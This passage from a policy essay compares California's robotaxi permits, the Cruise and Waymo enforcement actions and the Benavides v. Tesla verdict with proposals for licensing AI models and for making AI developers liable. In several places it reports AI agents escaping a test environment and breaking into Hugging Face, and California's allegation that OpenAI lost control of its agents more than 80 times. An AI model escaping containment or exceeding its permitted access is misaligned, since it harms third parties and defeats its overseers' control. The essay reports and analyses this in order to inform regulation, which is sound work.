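| Deployment | Nobody in the car | A further 50,000 without a driver |

Heavy trucks, which the old rules excluded, need 500,000 miles at each stage.

Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to expose a badly flawed system, but it is weak evidence about the rate of injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. If a company has no injury crashes over that distance, the rule of three only rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

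The DMV therefore must rely heavily on the company's safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm briefing, explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas. The DMV evaluates its substance and may bring in outside experts. This is close to what the NTSB asked NHTSA to require after the Tempe crash, although California's deployment rules do not credit the NTSB.

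Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury. The rules do not define the phrase, which gives the DMV a lot of discretion. But a precise threshold would be hard to write without an objective driving test for software.

A robotaxi company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, CPUC permits require an underlying DMV permit, and companies with a pilot permit cannot charge fares. A company may therefore have the DMV's approval to run driverless cars on the street but still be unable to sell rides in them.

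### How the operational design domain limits a permit

The company proposes its own limits. Under the deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, it must describe its operational design domain and certify that it has designed its cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside that domain. It must also list conditions the cars cannot handle reliably, such as certain kinds of bad weather, and explain what a car will do if it meets them, such as pulling out of traffic and stopping or letting a remote driver take over. Local authorities receive a list of the roads, days and hours of operation.

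Suppose a company has a permit for city streets at up to 35 mph and wants to add freeways at 65 mph. Either the new type of road or the speed increase of more than 15 mph is enough to require the DMV's approval before the company can offer freeway rides. The company must drive another 25,000 test miles, update its safety case and pay a $3,275 fee. It also needs approval to enter a new area, change its days or hours, add a vehicle model, change the level of automation or remove a listed restriction.

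Software updates are not on this list. In 2025, a Waymo software release led cars to drive past stopped school buses. The release changed how the cars behaved on roads they already used, so a similar one today would apparently need no new approval. This is convenient for companies that update their software often, but it means the permit regulates a car's driving behaviour less closely than the area it drives in.

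The permit also gives the DMV information that NHTSA does not routinely collect or publish. Companies with deployment permits must report their mileage every quarter, which NHTSA declined to require in its crash reporting order. They must also send the DMV their full federal crash reports, and they would have to keep reporting to California even if NHTSA withdrew its order.

A deployment permit has no expiry date. If something goes wrong, the DMV can reduce the fleet, the hours or the operational design domain, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

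### The Cruise suspension

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

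Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The video the DMV saw ended when the car first stopped, and according to the order, Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the rest of the video on October 13.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two grounds. It found that the cars were not safe for the public, because they might respond dangerously after hitting someone. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder to evaluate the cars in time.

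The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing, but not its permit to test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could therefore keep working on its software under human supervision. The DMV had earlier asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, InsideEVs reported.

Cruise's reports to the federal government were incomplete too. NHTSA's *Consent Order* states that on October 3 Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included what happened after the crash. Later that day it filed a written report, due within one day of the crash, which didn't mention the dragging. The ten-day update also left it out, even though the form calls for a description of events after the crash. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3.

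| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of the deployment and driverless testing permits |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, and at least two years of extra reports on mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a deferred prosecution agreement |
| CPUC | $112,500 fine |

In the agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The CPUC's fine settled allegations that Cruise had covered up the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

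The three payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension hurt Cruise much more. It ended the company's driverless service in California, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

About a month after the crash, Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported. By then the DMV had taken the cars out of driverless service in California. A software update could not show that Cruise would be honest with regulators after the next crash.

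### Waymo's freeway restriction

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen such incidents. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo resumed the rides later in the year.

The problem recurred in early November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

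On November 11 the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar driverless freeway driving. A DMV spokesperson said the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where workers were present (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Earlier restrictions and corrective actions had not solved the problem. The DMV announced the decision six days later, on November 17 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

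Waymo said that its cars hit nothing in the Highway 101 incident and that nobody was hurt. The DMV therefore acted largely on near misses, which NHTSA's crash reporting order doesn't cover. It kept the restriction narrow, so Waymo could continue driving on ordinary streets. The 2026 rules allow the DMV to order a partial restriction of this kind, whereas in 2023 it had asked Cruise to reduce its fleet.

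Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the DMV has no authority there. KQED reported that California's restriction covered testing as well as normal operation. Potter reported that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, but did not specify where, so both reports could be correct.

Waymo filed two federal recalls, one about closed freeway lanes and the other about directions from people controlling traffic by hand. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the recalls on November 21. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three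 more on November 9.

Waymo had fixed the hand signal problem before it filed the recall, but it had no final fix for the freeway problem when Rivers wrote on November 30. Its interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways, which the DMV had already required in California.

### What a permit can do that a recall cannot

A recall depends on a defect, which NHTSA may need months to establish if the manufacturer disagrees. California's DMV can restrict a permit once it determines there is an imminent hazard, even if nobody yet knows which part of the software is at fault. The company then has to show that it has corrected the problem. The DMV has set no date for Waymo's return to freeways.

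Under a permit system, a regulator can also take a company's cars off the road for misleading it about safety. Misleading NHTSA can bring fines and prosecution, as it did for Cruise, but does not make a car defective. The permit rule is useful because regulators depend on companies for most of the evidence about how their software behaves.

California's order applies only to freeways in the state, while the recall covers Waymo's cars everywhere and requires the company to provide a remedy. If Waymo had not paused freeway rides elsewhere, its cars could have kept driving past construction workers in Arizona after California had found this too dangerous.

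The two powers can also reinforce each other. Companies must send the DMV a copy of any federal defect report on the day they file it. The DMV can then immediately suspend the permit for any vehicle with an open recall of its driving system. Read literally, that rule might let the DMV suspend Waymo's whole California fleet over a fault that affects only freeways. The DMV has not done this, and doing so might make companies more reluctant to file recalls voluntarily.

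### Proposals to license AI models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licenses. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Under the framework, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents, and the licensing body could audit applicants.

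The Blumenthal-Hawley framework does not name an existing licensing system as its model. The "safety brakes" it calls for are requirements to tell people when AI is making decisions about them and to let them ask for a human review, though the term sounds like vehicle regulation.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, states that it is based mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. It also draws on the history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1937 a US company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent after checking only its flavor, appearance and smell. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them.

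Under the proposal, a developer planning to train a model above a computing threshold would first need a training authorization. To get one, the developer would have to describe the model, forecast its capabilities and agree to safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would set the requirements the model had to meet before release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the legal conditions of release and the safety measures required afterwards.

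The proposal supports its choice of model by citing the safety record of US commercial aviation, which it puts at two deaths between 2010 and 2024. Aircraft certification is only one reason for that record, along with pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 before two crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges several problems. A developer might use an unapproved model internally. Regulators might not be able to list all the requirements, and they might not find reliable experiments to test them. A threshold based on computing power might also put safe models through the approval process. The first three problems are harder for AI than for aircraft, because aviation regulators already know much of what they have to measure.

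Stein and Dunlop's *Safe Before Sale* (2023), another proposal, applies lessons from the FDA's regulation of medicines to general-purpose models. The choice of precedent matters because most US car models go on sale without prior approval, whereas new drugs and aircraft types need it. Federal car law therefore offers little support for requiring government approval of AI models in advance. California's permits are a closer match, but these two proposals take their main lessons from federal agencies.

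A more recent Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given it 45 days of access to models before release. Opponents blocked the bill in September 2026, as AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Unlike the similarly named NTSB, which investigates accidents, the board would have examined models before release.

Access before release is useful only if the examiners have enough time and expertise, and someone can act on what they find. A 45-day examination might uncover a dangerous capability, but if no one has the power to delay the release, the examiners can only warn about it. Companies can also decline to join voluntary agreements, as many did with NHTSA's safety self-assessments. Frontier developers are fewer and more closely watched, so a larger share of them may take part, but a company can still leave when a rival is about to overtake it.

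### Levels of AGI

The clearest borrowing from vehicle rules is in a research paper, *Levels of AGI* (2023), rather than a licensing proposal. In it, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. They cited SAE's levels of driving automation and hoped their own levels would similarly provide a common language for comparing systems and discussing risk and policy.

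"Levels of AGI" ranks performance on its main scale from Level 0, meaning no AI, to Level 5, for systems that outperform all humans. A Level 2 system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. Level 3 requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults or above, and Level 4 at the 99th. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately because a program can be superhuman at chess but unable to do anything else.

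SAE's levels, by contrast, do not rank performance, so they are closer to a second scale in *Levels of AGI*. That scale describes how much autonomy people give an AI system, from using it as a tool to letting it act as an independent agent. Morris and colleagues stress that a capable system does not have to operate with full autonomy.

This borrowing is documented, but it involves vocabulary rather than regulation. A license could refer to such levels, as US bills refer to SAE's, but the performance levels would be a poor basis for one because a model that ranks below the median adult in most subjects could still be dangerously good at finding security flaws. The autonomy scale might be more useful, because a regulator could require stronger safeguards as a model takes more actions without human approval.

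### Who gets to write the rules

California's permits fill a gap in federal law. According to Automotive Fleet, the DMV accepted in an earlier round of rulemaking that NHTSA has authority over vehicle safety standards. The state tries to stay within its own authority by requiring companies to certify that they meet federal standards. Even so, Covington warns that federal law may override some of the 2026 rules, including those requiring a two-way voice device for emergencies and an indicator that the driving system is on.

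In 2017, Congress considered two bills that would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, while leaving them in charge of registration, insurance and traffic law. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, in October. The House bill would also have let NHTSA eventually exempt up to 100,000 vehicles a year per manufacturer from existing standards, up from 2,500.

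Preemption was one reason the Senate bill failed. In March 2018 five Democratic senators, including Blumenthal, objected that the bill would displace state safety rules indefinitely, even if NHTSA never wrote federal ones. The full Senate never voted on it, and both bills expired when that Congress ended.

Like the 2017 bill it is named after, the current SELF DRIVE Act would replace state rules on automated driving with a federal system. It would also require companies to prepare safety cases, which partly answers the objection that nothing would replace the state rules. Critics can still ask whether NHTSA would have to approve the safety case before a car went on the road, as the DMV does in California.

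The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that delaying automated cars leads to more deaths and that differing state rules prevent a national market. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the research organization RAND, gives the first claim some support. It modeled what would happen if automated cars went on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver. In most scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting until the cars were nearly perfect, partly because the cars kept improving.

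According to Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a permit delay kept Waymo from driving 100 million miles on city streets, and people drove those miles instead, there would probably be about 20 more of these crashes.

That estimate does not apply to the freeway restriction, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. It also does not apply to a new company whose software is worse. The argument about delay holds only if the cars are already safer than people, which a permit is supposed to check. Regulators could reduce the harm from delay by quickly approving companies with strong evidence of safety, instead of dropping the check for everyone.

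The argument about a national market is stronger. A robotaxi company may have to prepare different documents for each state, and a truck crossing state lines may have to meet several sets of rules in one trip. California also has influence beyond its borders, as Waymo's nationwide freeway pause shows. Companies can reasonably complain that one state's officials affect services in states whose voters did not elect them.

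Defenders of state rules reply that a national market needs a national standard, and there is still none for driving competence. They can also cite November 2026, when California barred Waymo from freeways before the company's federal recall became public. This is good evidence that someone should be able to restrict operations quickly, but not that it has to be a state, since a federal permit office could have protected workers in every state at once.

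### Preemption of state AI laws

A similar dispute has developed over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Unlike the moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on advanced AI with federal duties.

The bill therefore offers more in exchange for preemption than the 2017 driving bills did, at least on paper. Its weak point is enforcement, because states could lose their laws before the new federal office had enough staff to take over their work. A compromise would keep each state duty in force until the corresponding federal one was operating.

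States have a weaker claim to regulate AI models than to regulate robotaxis. Streets, weather and emergency services differ locally, and city officials may know about a dangerous junction that a company has missed. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon does not depend on the state where its user lives. A single national test would avoid repeating the same expensive evaluation in each state.

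But the burden of the existing state AI laws is easy to overstate. The reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois differ mainly in when developers must report and to whom, and none of the three states requires a licence. The states have also moved faster than Congress, which has failed for almost a decade to agree on preempting state rules for self-driving cars. If the FRONTIER Act fails, state laws may remain the main US rules for frontier developers for some time.

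### Staged release

Expanding access in stages works for AI models, and developers have done it without a permit system. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four increasingly large versions over nine months, while it and others studied possible misuse. A modern equivalent might begin with tests on isolated computers, then allow use by the developer's staff and a few vetted customers, and then open to the public. Downloads of the model would come last because the developer could not reverse that step.

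An AI regulator could require new evidence at each stage, much as California does before a company can test cars without a driver. Moving an AI system back a stage is harder. The DMV returned Cruise to testing with a safety driver, who could prevent some accidents, but an AI developer's staff may not be able to supervise hundreds of agents that act faster than people can read.

### Where the domain breaks down

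Developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent of the maps Waymo uses to keep its cars off freeways. The same question about how a disease spreads may come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack, and users often find ways around a model's refusals. A developer therefore could not honestly certify, as a California robotaxi company must, that its product is designed to be incapable of operating outside its permitted domain.

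Limits on what a model can reach are more workable than limits on what it can discuss. A permit might allow a model to write code but not to run it on outside computers, or to work unsupervised for an hour but not for a week. The developer would need approval before giving the model internet access or letting it spend money, just as a robotaxi company needs approval before driving on freeways. Testers could check such limits. The limits can also fail, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in, but an investigator could still tell that the agents had crossed a boundary.

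The permit would also have to deal with updates. California can leave most software changes to the company because the roads, speeds and hours stay the same. But a model update can add a dangerous ability without changing who may use the model or which tools it has. Requiring approval for every update would be slow and expensive, so a regulator might ask for a short set of capability tests after each one and a full review only if the results changed substantially.

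### Risk before release

California can wait to require a permit until a robotaxi leaves a private track, but a model can cause harm before its developer offers it to anyone. Thieves could steal its weights, or it could break out of a test. A licence required only for public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

*Certified Safe* tries to solve this by starting the approval process before training. That closes the gap but requires the regulator to decide when it knows least about the model, since a developer can only estimate what the model will be able to do. The initial authorization could instead focus on what an inspector can check in advance, such as whether the computers are isolated, who has access to the weights and whether staff can stop the training. The regulator would then assess the model itself after training, when it can be tested.

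The rule under which Cruise lost its permit would be easier to apply to AI models, because it does not depend on roads or a bounded domain. A regulator can ask whether a developer told the truth about an incident without measuring how safe the model is. California's SB 53 already prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that violates this prohibition faces a fine, but it has no permit to lose and can keep offering the model.

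## Who pays when the machine causes harm

The fines Cruise paid after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023 went to governments. The pedestrian got compensation through a separate settlement, which news reports put at $8 million to $12 million. Permits, recalls and incident reports may prevent the next injury, but they don't compensate someone already hurt. That person usually has to rely on tort law, which lets people sue over harm. Courts have long applied it to industrial machines, as in the Williams family's suit over a death caused by a robot in 1979, but they have decided very few cases about general-purpose models.

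### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims start with negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused an injury or loss that the law compensates. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a Lawfare article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), points out that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Frontier AI developers therefore already owe it, without any new AI law.

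The US judge Learned Hand proposed that skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Suppose a $20,000 fence would remove a 1% chance of a robot injury costing $5 million. *PL* is $50,000, so a factory owner who doesn't buy the fence is negligent. Courts rarely have such exact figures, and nobody has a reliable value for *P* for the most serious AI risks.

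Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out Florida's version. A claimant must prove that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous when it left the manufacturer, and that this condition caused the injury. The defect can be in the manufacturing, the design or the warnings.

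Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. In a claim about warnings, the claimant must prove that the warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury. Manufacturers have no duty to warn of obvious dangers.

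Strict liability means liability without proof of carelessness. Lawyers often call product liability strict, although its risk-utility test weighs costs and risks much as negligence does. A purer form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. The claimant has to prove little more than that the activity caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely recognize new abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also usually decline to apply the rule once a dangerous object has left the defendant's control, which would make it hard to use against the developer of an open-weight model.

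### The prosecution in Tempe

After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

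Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

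The term doesn't imply that the operator is innocent. Vasquez was supposed to watch the road and didn't. But the NTSB found that Uber's weak supervision and poor risk assessment had also contributed to the crash, and only Vasquez faced charges. This is partly because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a crime, and it is often hard to fit bad management into the definition of a crime.

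An AI company could create the same problem by having an employee approve everything an AI agent does. If the agent proposes hundreds of actions an hour, the employee can't examine each one properly. The approval would add little safety, but it would let the company blame the employee for harm the agent causes.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility more finely. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for such roads, and was traveling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

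Tesla's data showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian. The car sounded no alarm and did not brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency braking.

The plaintiffs attacked the design of Autopilot more than its behavior in the last few seconds. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* traces the complaint that Autopilot works outside its operational design domain back to Joshua Brown's death in 2016. It also notes that Benavides was the first of these cases with a third-party victim, who had never agreed to rely on the software.

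The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, testified as an expert for the plaintiffs.

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. He had admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Judge Beth Bloom sent the case to a jury anyway, because an injury can have several legal causes and none of them has to be the main one. McGee had also testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

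In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The table shows how the award was calculated.

| | Parents of Benavides Leon | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59.00 million | $70.00 million | $129.00 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.53 million | $46.90 million | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.47 million | $23.10 million | $42.57 million |
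| Punitive damages against Tesla | Shared | Shared | $200.00 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.57 million |

Compensatory damages pay for the harm, while punitive damages punish a defendant and deter others. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of compensatory damages, so Tesla doesn't owe the $86.43 million assigned to McGee. He had settled separately with the plaintiffs, and few drivers could pay that much. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer, which was much less than the damages against it.

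Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending that summer.

Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the cap should be calculated after compensatory damages are reduced for McGee's share. That would limit punitive damages to about $127.7 million, three times $42.57 million, and bring Tesla's total down to $170.3 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. Tesla also argued that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $85.1 million.

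Tesla would prefer to pay no punitive damages. A Florida state appeals court had ruled them out earlier in 2025 in a suit over another fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla says the two cases are practically identical. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict or at least apply the lower cap.

The appeal also challenges the finding of a defect. Florida law judges a design by what engineers knew when the company made the product. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) names three features the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It says that none was customary in 2019 and that punishing a company for adding one safety feature without adding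 others will deter innovation.

This argument is strongest on braking, since a car that stops for objects beside the road may also stop for harmless ones and cause a rear-end crash. It is weaker on the other two features, because General Motors had since 2017 sold Super Cruise, a system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla has a better argument on causation, because even the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot.

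### Treating the company as the driver

*Benavides* took more than four years to reach a verdict, and the plaintiffs needed experts to prove a design defect. For cars that drive themselves, some lawyers propose simplifying claims by treating the company as the driver. Law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman have suggested that US courts hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer pay when the computer falls short. If a careful person would have stopped for a pedestrian and the car didn't, the claimant wouldn't have to find the fault in the software.

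The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a version of this idea into law. Each vehicle approved as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on but must still insure the car and take over when the system gives enough warning. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

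Compensation follows a separate rule in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act amended. If a car hits a cyclist while driving itself, the cyclist claims from the car's insurer. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The technical dispute is then between two companies that can afford experts, and the cyclist doesn't have to wait for the result.

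The immunity would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Uber's car was a prototype that needed supervision, and Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the human was still the driver in both cases. UK law therefore leaves drivers in the moral crumple zone for most of the automation people use today. The 2024 Act does address one cause of misplaced trust by restricting marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it can't.

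An AI agent that books travel or writes software from a one-line instruction is like a self-driving car in that the user names the goal and the software chooses the steps. Holding the developer liable for those steps would be reasonable when the user asked for something harmless. But a user can instruct an agent to commit fraud, whereas a passenger can't tell a robotaxi to run someone over. Courts also have a good idea of how a careful driver behaves and could judge a self-driving car by that standard. They could likewise compare a model's tax advice with an accountant's, but many of a model's uses have no comparable human profession.

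### European liability rules for software

The European Parliament made the clearest attempt to bring motor insurance into AI law. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, it suggested compulsory insurance for damage by autonomous robots, "as is already the case, for instance, with cars", and a fund to cover uninsured harm. In 2020 it proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with payments for death or injury capped at €2 million.

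The European Commission adopted neither idea. Its proposed 2022 AI Liability Directive kept ordinary fault-based claims and tried to make them easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

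The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products of all kinds and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of business. It treats cars and robots like other products.

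Several of its provisions could help someone injured by an AI system. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a safety update. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, unlike the plaintiffs in *Benavides*.

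But the directive lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for work. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the July 2026 break-in.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

In the United States, courts largely decide whether software counts as a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, courts had ruled on this only a few times, and had mostly held that software wasn't a product unless it was part of a physical object. A car's driving software easily meets that condition, but a model that people use through a website does not.

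In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

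The distinction works for features such as age checks or an alert when a user mentions self-harm. It is harder to apply to a model's tendency to flatter users, which comes from training and is visible only in what the model writes. The risk-utility test might still work, because a developer can run the same conversations through two versions of a model and measure which gives fewer dangerous replies. The consumer-expectation test helps less while people disagree about what an ordinary user expects a chatbot to do.

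*Garcia* has already had a small influence on vehicle law. A month after the ruling, Judge Bloom cited it in *Benavides* for the rule that a warning claim fails if the user already knew of the danger. She could cite a chatbot case in a car case because both fell under Florida's general product liability law.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would set a national rule on who pays when AI causes harm. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. These are standard categories of product liability and are not specific to vehicles. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire in January 2027.

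### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, meaning activities that unreasonably interfere with the health, safety or property of a community. Both laws are much older than AI, and neither comes from vehicle or product law.

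Under these laws, Bonta doesn't have to show that anyone suffered bodily injury, the requirement that left much of the incident outside SB 53's reporting rule. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

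Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He told US media that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

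A public nuisance claim suits a danger that threatens everyone with a connected computer, but its limits are vague. Oklahoma's highest court rejected such a claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, partly because it feared that any product could become a nuisance. OpenAI could also argue that it has already fixed the problem. The state would probably reply that the 80 incidents show a continuing danger. The state is suing mainly to stop and punish the conduct, and its claims do not include compensation for Hugging Face.

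### Harm that passes through other people

After most car crashes, the victim knows at once that a vehicle caused the injury, and often which one. The car's data may still be hard to get. In *Benavides*, the parties fought over how Tesla had handled the car's records, although the judge rejected the accusation that it had hidden or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But everyone knew there was a car to examine. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI played a part, let alone which company's model the thief used.

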